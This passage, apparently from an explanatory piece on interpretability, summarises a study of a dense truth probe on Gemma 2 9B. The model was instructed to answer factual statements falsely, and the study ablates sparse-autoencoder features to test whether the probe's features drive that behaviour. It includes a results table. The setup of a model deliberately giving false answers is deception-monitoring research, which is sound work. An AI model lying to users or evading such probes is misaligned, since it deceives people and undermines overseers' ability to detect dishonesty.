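Another possible test is to ablate the classifier's features inside the language model and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that this answers a different question. They studied a dense truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which had instructions to respond falsely to factual statements with "True" or "False". An SAE makes it possible to split the probe's score into contributions from individual features:

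$$w\cdot x\;\approx\;\sum_i f_i(x)\,(w\cdot W^{dec}_i)$$

The researchers ranked features by the size of $w\cdot W^{dec}_i$, which measures how closely a feature's decoder vector aligns with the probe's direction $w$. They also ranked them by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then ablated sets of 16 features, including one set chosen by an optimisation that also took into account how active each feature was.

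| Features ablated | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features most closely aligned with the probe shifted its score three times as much as ablating those high on both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. A feature can therefore affect the probe's score without much affecting the model's behaviour. Ablation also did not make the model honest. In one test of the features high on both rankings, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

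These results come from one model, one layer and one task. They also show a smaller divide between reading and behaviour than the paper's title suggests, since the features that contributed most to the probe's score changed the most answers. Alignment alone was a poor guide because it doesn't account for how active a feature is. A builder can find which features a dense probe uses to separate two classes by multiplying each feature's alignment by the difference in its average activation between the classes.

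A burglary detector only reads activations, so the features it uses don't have to affect the model's answers. A list of its most important features also can't replace the tests on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regressions for the truth task with different amounts of regularisation, training accuracy was always at least 98%, but the most strongly regularised probe shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unregularised one.
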